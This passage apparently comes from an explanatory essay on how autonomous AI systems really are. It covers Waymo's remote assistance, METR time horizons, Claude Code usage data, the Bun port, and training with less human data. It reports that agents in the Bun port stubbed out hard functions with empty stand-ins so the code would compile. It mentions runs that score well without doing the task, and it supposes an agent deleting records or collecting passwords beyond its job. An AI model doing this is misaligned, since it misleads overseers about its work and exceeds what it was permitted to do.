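But this calculation doesn't show that requests are rare. If each answer took an agent ten seconds, 11,760 agent-hours would allow about 4.2 million answers a week, or roughly one per mile. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo operator who told Reuters in 2021 of having to intervene about 30 times a day. If each of today's agents gave 30 answers in an eight-hour shift, they would give about 44,000 a week, or one every 91 miles. This is only an illustration, because the operator's job may have been quite different from the present one. Waymo's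 staffing is compatible with both rates, though one is about a hundred times the other.

Waymo could settle how much its cars rely on remote agents by publishing how often they request help. It declined, saying that competitors would learn about its engineering and that the raw number isn't important because the software resolves most requests itself. This second argument is a good reason to also publish how often agents' answers reach a car before it has resolved the question, but not a good reason to withhold both rates. May Mobility objected that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so their figures could mislead, but a shared definition would fix that.

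Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen over time, which is plausible but impossible to check. Motional did give percentages, reporting that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars get around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. This suggests that the cars improved at that task, but it doesn't measure how much help they need overall. If the total number of interactions had grown fifteenfold, Motional's staff would be helping with obstacles as often as before.

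### The power failure in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some Waymo cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking and failed to cross intersections, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. So many requested confirmation at once that the agents fell behind, and Waymo accepts that the delays added to congestion on streets that were already jammed. The company eventually suspended the service and had the cars pull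 over.

A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. They can easily handle 60 requests a minute on an ordinary day. If a power failure raises that to 200, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than four minutes for an answer. A car stopped that long in an intersection blocks other traffic, including other Waymos. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, some robotaxis were blocking one another, and agents who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam.

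The power failure was close to an unplanned test of how the cars operate without live human help. Some of them couldn't complete an ordinary task, crossing a road, until a person replied, which counts against their operational autonomy in that situation. But the test was messy because the agents were slow but still working, the streets were already congested, and Waymo hasn't published how many of the 7,000 crossings took place without an agent's answer.

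The cars may also have had more skill than they were allowed to use. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in the early days of the service. After the December power failure, it changed its emergency procedures and gave cars information about power failures so that they could cross "more decisively". If the cars can now cross dark intersections safely without confirmation, they mainly lacked permission in December, like a coding agent that stops because nobody is there to approve an installation. If they start making mistakes there, the remote agents' confirmations were preventing mistakes. The next large power failure should provide some evidence.

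### When the car doesn't ask

Remote assistance can't help a car whose software doesn't recognize that anything is wrong. This may have happened on California's freeways in November 2026. On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another Waymo tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back.

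California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It had already done so once in 2026, after similar incidents in May, but its corrections hadn't solved the problem. On November 20 it issued a recall that covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone is directing traffic by hand. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that these situations are hard because driving is partly social. People who have never seen a patrol car weave across the lanes with its lights on will usually slow down anyway.

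These failures are serious, but they aren't evidence of a hidden driver. A car that enters a work zone with nobody steering it is driving autonomously, but badly. It might have been safer if its software had stopped and requested human advice. A falling rate of requests therefore isn't always an improvement. It could mean that the software interprets more scenes correctly, or that it has become overconfident about scenes it misinterprets. Regulators would need to compare requests with errors to tell which.

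### What the crash figures measure

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents suggest. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that over that distance they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

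Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large advantage when they studied four cities and counted crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate per mile 68% below that of human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Neither comparison settles whether the cars are safe on freeways. Waymo has described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, and the institute's data end before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025.

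All these figures describe cars with remote assistants available, so they can't show how safe the cars would be alone. The assistants probably do little to prevent sudden collisions, though, because an answer that takes seconds is too slow when a child runs into the road. In Santa Monica, a Waymo traveling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. A remote assistant became involved only after the braking; according to the NTSB, the assistant called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to the curb. Assistants may still prevent some crashes indirectly by guiding cars away from hazards, and a wrong answer like the one in Austin could cause a crash.

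### Rare help that a trip can't do without

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that what Waymo does "is not autonomous driving" but "highly automated", with a lot of people behind the scenes. Waymo calls the same cars "fully autonomous". They disagree partly about whether "autonomous" describes the car or the whole service. A service with agents on duty day and night isn't autonomous, but the car drives itself whenever no one is advising it, which the staffing figures show is nearly all the time.

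The agents matter despite those figures. Suppose one ride in 200 would stop permanently without an agent's advice, and that giving the advice takes a minute. With 400,000 rides a week, 2,000 would end with a stuck car and a passenger looking for another way home if there were no agents. Helping those rides would take only 33 of the agents' 11,760 hours a week.

Markey's office and the companies also define dependence on people differently. The companies say that a vehicle that gets no answer can still reach a safe state. Aurora's trucks, for example, should pull off the freeway. Markey's office replies that a vehicle that has to stop until someone responds is relying on that person. Both can be right, because a truck on the shoulder may be safe but still not deliver its load. Some cars in San Francisco, however, failed to reach a safe state and stopped in intersections.

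Companies could measure the two kinds of dependence separately without stranding anyone. Whenever a car sends a request, its software could record what it would do if no answer came, and the company could replay the scene in a simulator to see the outcome. The car might finish the trip, park safely at the curb, or end up in an intersection or passing a school bus. If companies published the count of each outcome per thousand miles, the public could judge how much a car depends on its assistants far better than from the number of people on duty.

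## Language-model agents working without step-by-step help

A driverless car can request help from a remote assistant, but the payroll agent had no human help between six in the evening and midnight, so it had to handle every uncertain case with its model and tools. The evidence on how well agents do this is better than the evidence from robot demonstrations, because researchers can run an agent on the same task many times without human help.

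### How an agent takes a step

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to a program, often called a scaffold, that turns some of the text into actions. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the user's goal, a description of the available tools and a record of earlier steps. The model then outputs text, such as a command to run a software project's tests. The scaffold runs the tests, adds the results to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the run reaches a limit on time or tokens.

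When two of the payroll agent's tests failed, for example, the scaffold added the error messages to the record. The model's next reply was a request to open another file, although the scaffold contained no instruction to open it.

People can take part at several points, but not all of what they do is live help.

| When | What a person may do | Is it live help? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Set the goal, supply files, choose the tools | No, it is preparation |
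| When the agent presents a plan | Approve, reject or change it | Yes, especially if the person improves the plan |
| Before a tool runs | Allow or refuse the action | Yes, if the agent would otherwise stop, but it supplies permission rather than skill |
| While the agent works | Interrupt, correct it or take over | Yes, if the task might otherwise fail |
| When the agent has a question | Answer it | Yes, if the agent can't continue properly without an answer |
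| After the run | Check the result | Only if the person repairs it or sends the agent back to work |

Software can do much of this too. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) describes how agents built 11 features for an iPhone app in one 14.6-hour night. A manager agent approved a plan for each feature, another agent built it, two more reviewed it, and the manager added it to the app. The model was working for only 26% of the night, and the rest included tests, builds and waiting. The length of a run is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent did. The human work came between runs, when Blahunka changed the setup, and the next run produced twice as many features.

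### Tasks that take a person a week

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a predicted 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a human expert.

To measure how long tasks take humans, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as a four-hour task. When METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

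METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 16 hours and $b$ is 0.6, the agent should complete half of the 16-hour tasks and about 86% of the two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 3.2 hours.

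A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. It doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for two days, because the people METR hires know as little about each project as a new contractor would, and someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

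The growth in time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that long tasks are scarce and that the time humans need for them is more often guessed than it is for shorter tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Equal proportional increases in task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

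The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. METR's original tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and the new set adds some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

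In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-based estimates with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. A large gap is plausible because everyday work at these companies is messier than METR's original tasks. Given this gap, a one-week horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a week of any office job.

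Failures like these are evidence against the agents' operational autonomy on such work, because a person would have to improve the result before anyone could use it. They aren't evidence that people were secretly responsible for the successes, because an agent can finish a week-long programming task alone and still be unable to design a useful test.

### What people do while agents run

METR's tests show what agents can do without help, but users often do help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Half of the agent's turns, the periods between starting work and stopping, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. This increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released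 new models, which suggests that users were also giving the agent longer jobs as they came to trust it.

New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped checking every step, but many were apparently still watching. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to help the agent while it was working by correcting it or giving it technical information it lacked. Another 7% of interruptions came from users who already had what they needed.

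On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and needed a password or other access 12% of the time. These questions don't always mean the agent lacks skill, since a good human contractor would also ask which of two designs a customer preferred.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is good evidence that these users needed to help less, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

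Approval counts are harder to interpret. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of its plans, according to *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026). The rejections may have steered the agent away from mistakes, but the high approval rate may mean that users were approving requests without reading them.

An experiment by Anthropic supports this suspicion. 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* ("Auto mode becomes Claude Code's default in five days, and Anthropic is paying the extra cost") describes how 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while software that classifies commands blocked it in 89% of cases. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking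 about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after more than 50 requests.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on several of its subscription plans have used auto mode by default since August 14, 2026, instead of asking the user for approval. The change removes many human approvals but probably much less human judgment. The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that 73% of the actions in a sample from its service for software developers seemed to involve a person in some way. Anthropic says its method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, and people who did approve an action may have clicked without evaluating it.

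Hours of human work are a better measure of help than clicks. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a reduction in human work of about 45%. The comparison doesn't show how far either model would have got without human work.

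### Porting Bun in 11 days

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) shows in more detail what a supervisor contributes to a large software project. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, Claude agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust while Sumner supervised. He estimates that the work would have taken a small team of engineers a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so Anthropic has an interest in the story. But Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code and found signs that it was already using the Rust version of Bun.

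Sumner chose the project and the language, then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, Sumner started work on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. As many as 64 agents worked at once.

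About two minutes into the full run, the agents began disrupting one another's work by using commands that affected the whole project. Sumner had Claude rewrite their instructions. A worse problem came later, when the agents had to make every part of the program compile, or translate into a form the computer could run. Some did this by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner gave the reviewing agents a new rule, and the practice stopped within a few hours.

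Those corrections were live help, and the project might have failed without them. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and looking for such problems, but can't have checked all the code. The agents added more than a million lines. Even at a rapid 1,000 lines an hour, reading them would take more than 1,000 hours, and 11 days contain only 264.

The agents could do so much work without a person checking it because Bun already had tests, containing about a million individual checks, that worked with either language. When a test failed, agents used the error message to find and fix the fault. The tests had been prepared beforehand, and agents could use them without consulting Sumner. Translating an old program with few tests would probably require much more human help.

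The agents were therefore highly autonomous when translating and repairing individual files, but less so across the whole project. To find out how much less, Sumner could run the port again with the same guide and tests, without making corrections along the way.

### Checking the result afterwards

People can also check an agent's work after it finishes. When METR tests an agent, software and staff search the finished runs for any where the agent may have scored well without doing the task. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores where necessary. This makes the results more trustworthy but doesn't help the agent, which has already stopped.

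Checking a model's work sometimes turns into helping with it. Suppose a model writes a mathematical proof and three mathematicians review it. If they only confirm that the finished proof is right, they haven't helped the model find it. If they repair a faulty step, that repair is live help. If they only simplify the argument, they make it easier to read, but the ideas still came from the model.

### Upkeep and aims

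All these agents depended on people to keep their computers working, so even an agent that completes a week-long task without advice isn't self-sufficient. During the Bun project, the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and Sumner had forgotten to raise a limit on how fast it could read and write files. At METR, staff often have to restart test runs because the equipment breaks or a task needs fixing.

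Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act. Such an agent might check a company's payroll every night and start a repair at 3 a.m. without being asked. Although it would choose when to act, it would still depend on the company for its job, and it would stop if the company canceled its account.

Success at a task can't show that an agent chose its own aims, because an agent pursuing an assigned goal may act exactly like one that wants the result for itself. Harmful conduct can't show this either, because an agent that deleted a company's records to make a test pass might still be pursuing its assigned goal. Researchers could get better evidence by giving one agent many unrelated jobs, such as fixing a payroll program, translating a manual and booking a hotel. If it collected passwords during all of them, though no job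 required it and no instruction suggested it, they would have reason to suspect an aim that its users hadn't given it. They would then have to find out whether its training had rewarded that behavior.

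## Experiments that train AI with less human data

An AI agent that finishes a week-long programming task alone may still owe its skill to the people whose work was used to train it. Researchers can test how much that skill depends on human work by training a system without some of the usual human data and measuring what it can do. Such experiments support or weaken the labor critique only where the critique predicts a result, and different versions of it predict different results.

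The narrowest view is that a model relays its annotators' judgment. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to this view in a post that Willison (2024) quoted, writing that people who "ask an AI" are really asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* gives his example of a request for the top ten sights in Amsterdam, which a model answers by imitating how labelers answered similar requests. If models do nothing more than this, removing the labelers' answers and ratings should leave them unable to answer such requests.

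On a broader version of this view, the ability comes from human culture. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to print, markets and library catalogs, which let people use what others have learned. In this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws on thousands of earlier job applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. If so, a model should keep most of its ability without labels, but not without human text.

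Neither result follows from the claim that companies exploit data workers, because a company can underpay people whether their work is essential or later turns out to be unnecessary.

### Go without human games

Early versions of AlphaGo learned from thousands of games between human players. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that used no human games. The system started with a neural network that made random moves, combined it with a search algorithm that looked ahead, and played against itself. After each round, training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

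After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

AlphaGo Zero's designers changed more than the use of human games, so the 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of those games. The older program used some board features hand-picked by engineers, had two networks instead of one, and judged positions partly by playing fast random games to the end. Still, AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without any human examples, so in Go neither annotators nor recorded human culture was necessary.

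Go is an unusually easy case because its rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. A computer can therefore generate millions of games and score each one correctly. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan write that their program used no human data or knowledge "beyond game rules".

Formal mathematics offers a similar check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on millions of problems that software had translated into a formal language. A program called Lean checked each proof, and AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper concludes that AI developers lack trustworthy rewards, not text. That is plausible for mathematics, but no program can check a cover letter as reliably as Lean checks a proof.

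### Forty labelers and sixteen principles

InstructGPT, from 2022, shows that a small amount of human labeling can improve a model on tasks the labels rarely covered. Its 40 or so contractors worked almost entirely in English, but the largest model could also follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and it wrote one. GPT-3, which had not been trained on the contractors' work, produced more story assignments instead.

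GPT-3 could already do such tasks when users worded their requests carefully, so the labelers hadn't taught it French. Their labels made the ability much easier to use. The fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

The labelers did influence how the model answered. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model began by saying there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspect it hedged so much partly because they had told labelers to reward humility. This fits Karpathy's description well, since the style of the answer came from the labelers even though most of the knowledge behind it did not.

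In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used human labels for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. They started with a model that human feedback had already made helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The model criticized its own answers according to a written principle, then rewrote them. In one example, it first recommended an app for getting into a neighbor's wifi, then rewrote the answer to advise against doing so. The researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers.

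That model then wrote pairs of answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picked the less harmful answer based on one of 16 principles the researchers had written. This produced 182,831 comparisons without any human judging harm. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a reward model, which they then used for ordinary reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the finished assistants and judged those trained this way less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm.

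The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. Earlier labelers had often rewarded evasive replies, such as "I can't answer that", but the crowd workers in the final test had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Some of the difference may come from this change in instructions. Even so, the assistant could still avoid harm without human labels for harmfulness, contrary to what the narrow version of the critique predicts. A supporter of the broader version could reply that the judging model had learned from human-written text what people consider harmful.

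### One update with a verifiable reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without human ratings or worked human answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took a pre-trained base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and went straight to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and in the required format.

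Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. Fifty are divisible by 2 and 33 by 3, but 16 are divisible by both, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. The model writes 16 attempts. Four subtract the overlap and get 67, while the other 12 don't and get 83. Apart from the reward for format, the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer matches the stored one and 0 if it doesn't.

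DeepSeek's algorithm then compares each attempt's reward, $r_i$, with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm changes the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

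Suppose a single weight, $w$, controls whether the model subtracts the overlap, which it does with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. A probability of 25% corresponds to a $w$ of about −1.10. Each correct attempt contributes an increase of 1.73 × 0.75. Each wrong attempt also contributes an increase, of 0.58 × 0.25, because making the mistake less likely makes the subtraction more likely. The average over all 16 attempts is 0.43. If the program adds this average to $w$, $w$ rises to about −0.67, and the chance of subtracting the overlap rises from 25% to 34%.

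A real update changes each of billions of weights far less, and the algorithm limits how much the model can change at once. DeepSeek repeated the process for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. People supplied the question and the answer, 67, but nobody showed the model how to handle an overlap. The reward reinforced whatever reasoning led to that answer.

Before this training, the model got 15.6% of the problems right on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students. Afterwards it got 77.9% right, well above the average human contestant's score. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it more often rechecked a step or tried another method.

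Human-edited examples still helped to make a usable product, though in this case they helped much more with communication than with mathematics. R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. For the released model, R1, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model produced more examples like theirs, and people checked the results. An early version trained on a few thousand such examples scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero, but only 59.0% on AIME. After further training, the finished R1 scored 83.3% on the instruction test and 79.8% on AIME.

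### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero still depended on questions from outside the model, and DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 math problems from exams and competitions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the need for outside questions in *Absolute Zero* by having one model invent and solve the problems.

The model writes a short program in Python and an input for it. Python runs the program twice to check that the output is the same each time. The model then sees part of the result and has to work out the rest, by predicting the output, finding an input that would produce a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples. Python checks the answer. The model also earns a reward for inventing good problems. This reward is higher the less often the model solves the problem itself, but zero if it never does. A problem it solves once in eight tries earns 0.875.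 The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input.

This training raised a code-specialized Qwen2.5 model's average score on math tests from 23.9 to 39.1 and on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its overall average was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best rival trained on human-chosen problems.

That victory is less clear because the rival, ORZ, had started from the general version of Qwen2.5. Zhao and colleagues also tried starting from the general version, and their reported gains imply an overall score of about 46.8, below ORZ's. With a Llama model, their method added 3.2 points, while a method that used human-chosen problems added 4.5. So the 57,000 problems used to train ORZ probably helped, but a model could make most of the same progress without them.

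By October 2026, researchers had extended this approach from short programs to jobs with many steps. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a test in which an agent operates simulated apps. One model, the proposer, explores the apps, describes a task and then carries it out, saving the apps' state at useful points along the way and at the end. A second, the solver, starts from the same point with only the task description. It earns the full reward if it leaves the apps in the proposer's final state, and part of the reward for each saved intermediate state it reaches. Because of this partial credit, the solver can learn even from a group of attempts that all fail.

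The larger agent completed 59.67% of the test tasks after training without any human-written tasks, about three percentage points less than the 62.65% it completed after training on human-written tasks instead. This comparison is more direct than the one between the AlphaGo programs, because it used the same apps and mainly changed who had written the training tasks. Human-written tasks were still useful, since agents did even better when they trained on their own tasks first and human-written ones afterwards.

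### Whether the ability was already there

Every language model in these experiments was first pre-trained on human text. DeepSeek's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this let the model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. They also found that some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Human raters had helped train some of those models, so a little of the raters' influence may have reached R1-Zero through these pages.

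In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any one try. Training raises its chance on one problem to 60% but lowers its chance on the other to zero. With a single try, the trained model averages 30%, compared with 2% for the base model. With 128 tries, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only one.

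Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models. The trained models solved more problems with one try at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at 128 tries. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in an easier set. For 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning.

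These findings count against the narrow version of the critique, because no annotator had rated the base models' math answers, but they fit the broader version well. They matter less to someone who wants an agent to work unattended. The payroll agent had one night, and nobody was there to pick the right repair out of 128. If training raises a model's chance of success on the first try from 2% to 60%, the model can do more without help, even if it could occasionally find all of those solutions before training.

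*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) examines in more detail what reinforcement learning adds. The researchers studied a small model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 19.32% with training. They had the untrained model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the untrained model only to begin each answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%.

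A model that improves that much because of one word clearly had ability it wasn't using. But most of the improvement required choices that the untrained model wouldn't have made. When Zhang and colleagues kept "Alright" but used the untrained model's first choices at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.74%, compared with 18.44% with the trained model's choices. And 4% of an answer that averages about 6,200 tokens is about 250 tokens, any of which can change the course of the rest of the answer.

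Other researchers dispute the idea that reinforcement learning can't add abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can build new lines of reasoning by making a model more reliable at the simple steps within them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in 170,000 tries. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time. The base model could also solve it in principle, but nobody would see it do so in practice. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough tries, so their measure is informative only for a realistic number of tries.

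Ordinary training can't reward a solution that the model never finds, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that giving a model problems in a suitable order can overcome this limit. It tests whether the trained model solves problems that the base model can't solve in the same large number of tries. AlphaGo Zero, whose network began with random moves, shows that reinforcement learning can in principle create great skill from nothing. How often that happens in language models is still unknown.

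None of these experiments removed human text from a language model's training altogether. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) came closest, by adding an earlier stage without any text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a rule about their neighbors. The researchers generated many of these patterns by computer and trained models to predict what came next, before moving on to ordinary text. The models then learned language up to 1.6 times faster, and did better than models that had spent the early stage on web text. This suggests that some of what a model usually learns from human writing, perhaps how to keep track of a complicated pattern, doesn't have to come from people, although these models still needed human text to learn vocabulary and facts about the world.

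### When models train on model output

Model collapse is the main evidence against the idea that models could replace people in writing training text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as a decline in performance as each generation of models trains on more and more output from earlier ones.

When models train on other models' output, rare information tends to disappear first. Suppose two of every 1,000 sentences in a dataset mention a rare disease, and a model that has learned these proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new sentences. There is a 13.5% chance that none of them mentions the disease, and a model trained only on those sentences would never learn that it exists. Over enough generations of models, the disease will almost certainly vanish. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), researchers have found that image generators collapse visibly and code models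 also get worse, while language models can remain fluent as they lose facts.

The outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the old data. In the example, the disease vanishes because each generation's sentences replace the previous ones. If developers keep the original 1,000 sentences and add the new ones, the two mentions stay in the dataset. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that replacing data and accumulating it can have sharply different results, though accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

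Researchers define model collapse in different ways. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its errors are significantly worse than they would have been with the same amount of natural data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) requires performance on new test questions to fall. A model that improved on its predecessor, but by much less than it would have with human data, could count as collapsed under only the first definition.

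Checking the output also helps. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* proposes a method in which software generates many new questions and selects those that target the current model's weaknesses. A strong labeler then supplies verified answers, and the next model trains on all the data collected so far. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which the verified part of a synthetic dataset worked much better than unverified output, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset.

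A poor checker can make matters worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) studies organizations that have little data of their own to check against. A small clinic, for example, might keep only the artificial patient records that resemble those of its few real patients. Each round of selection would then remove more of the variety needed to train the next model.

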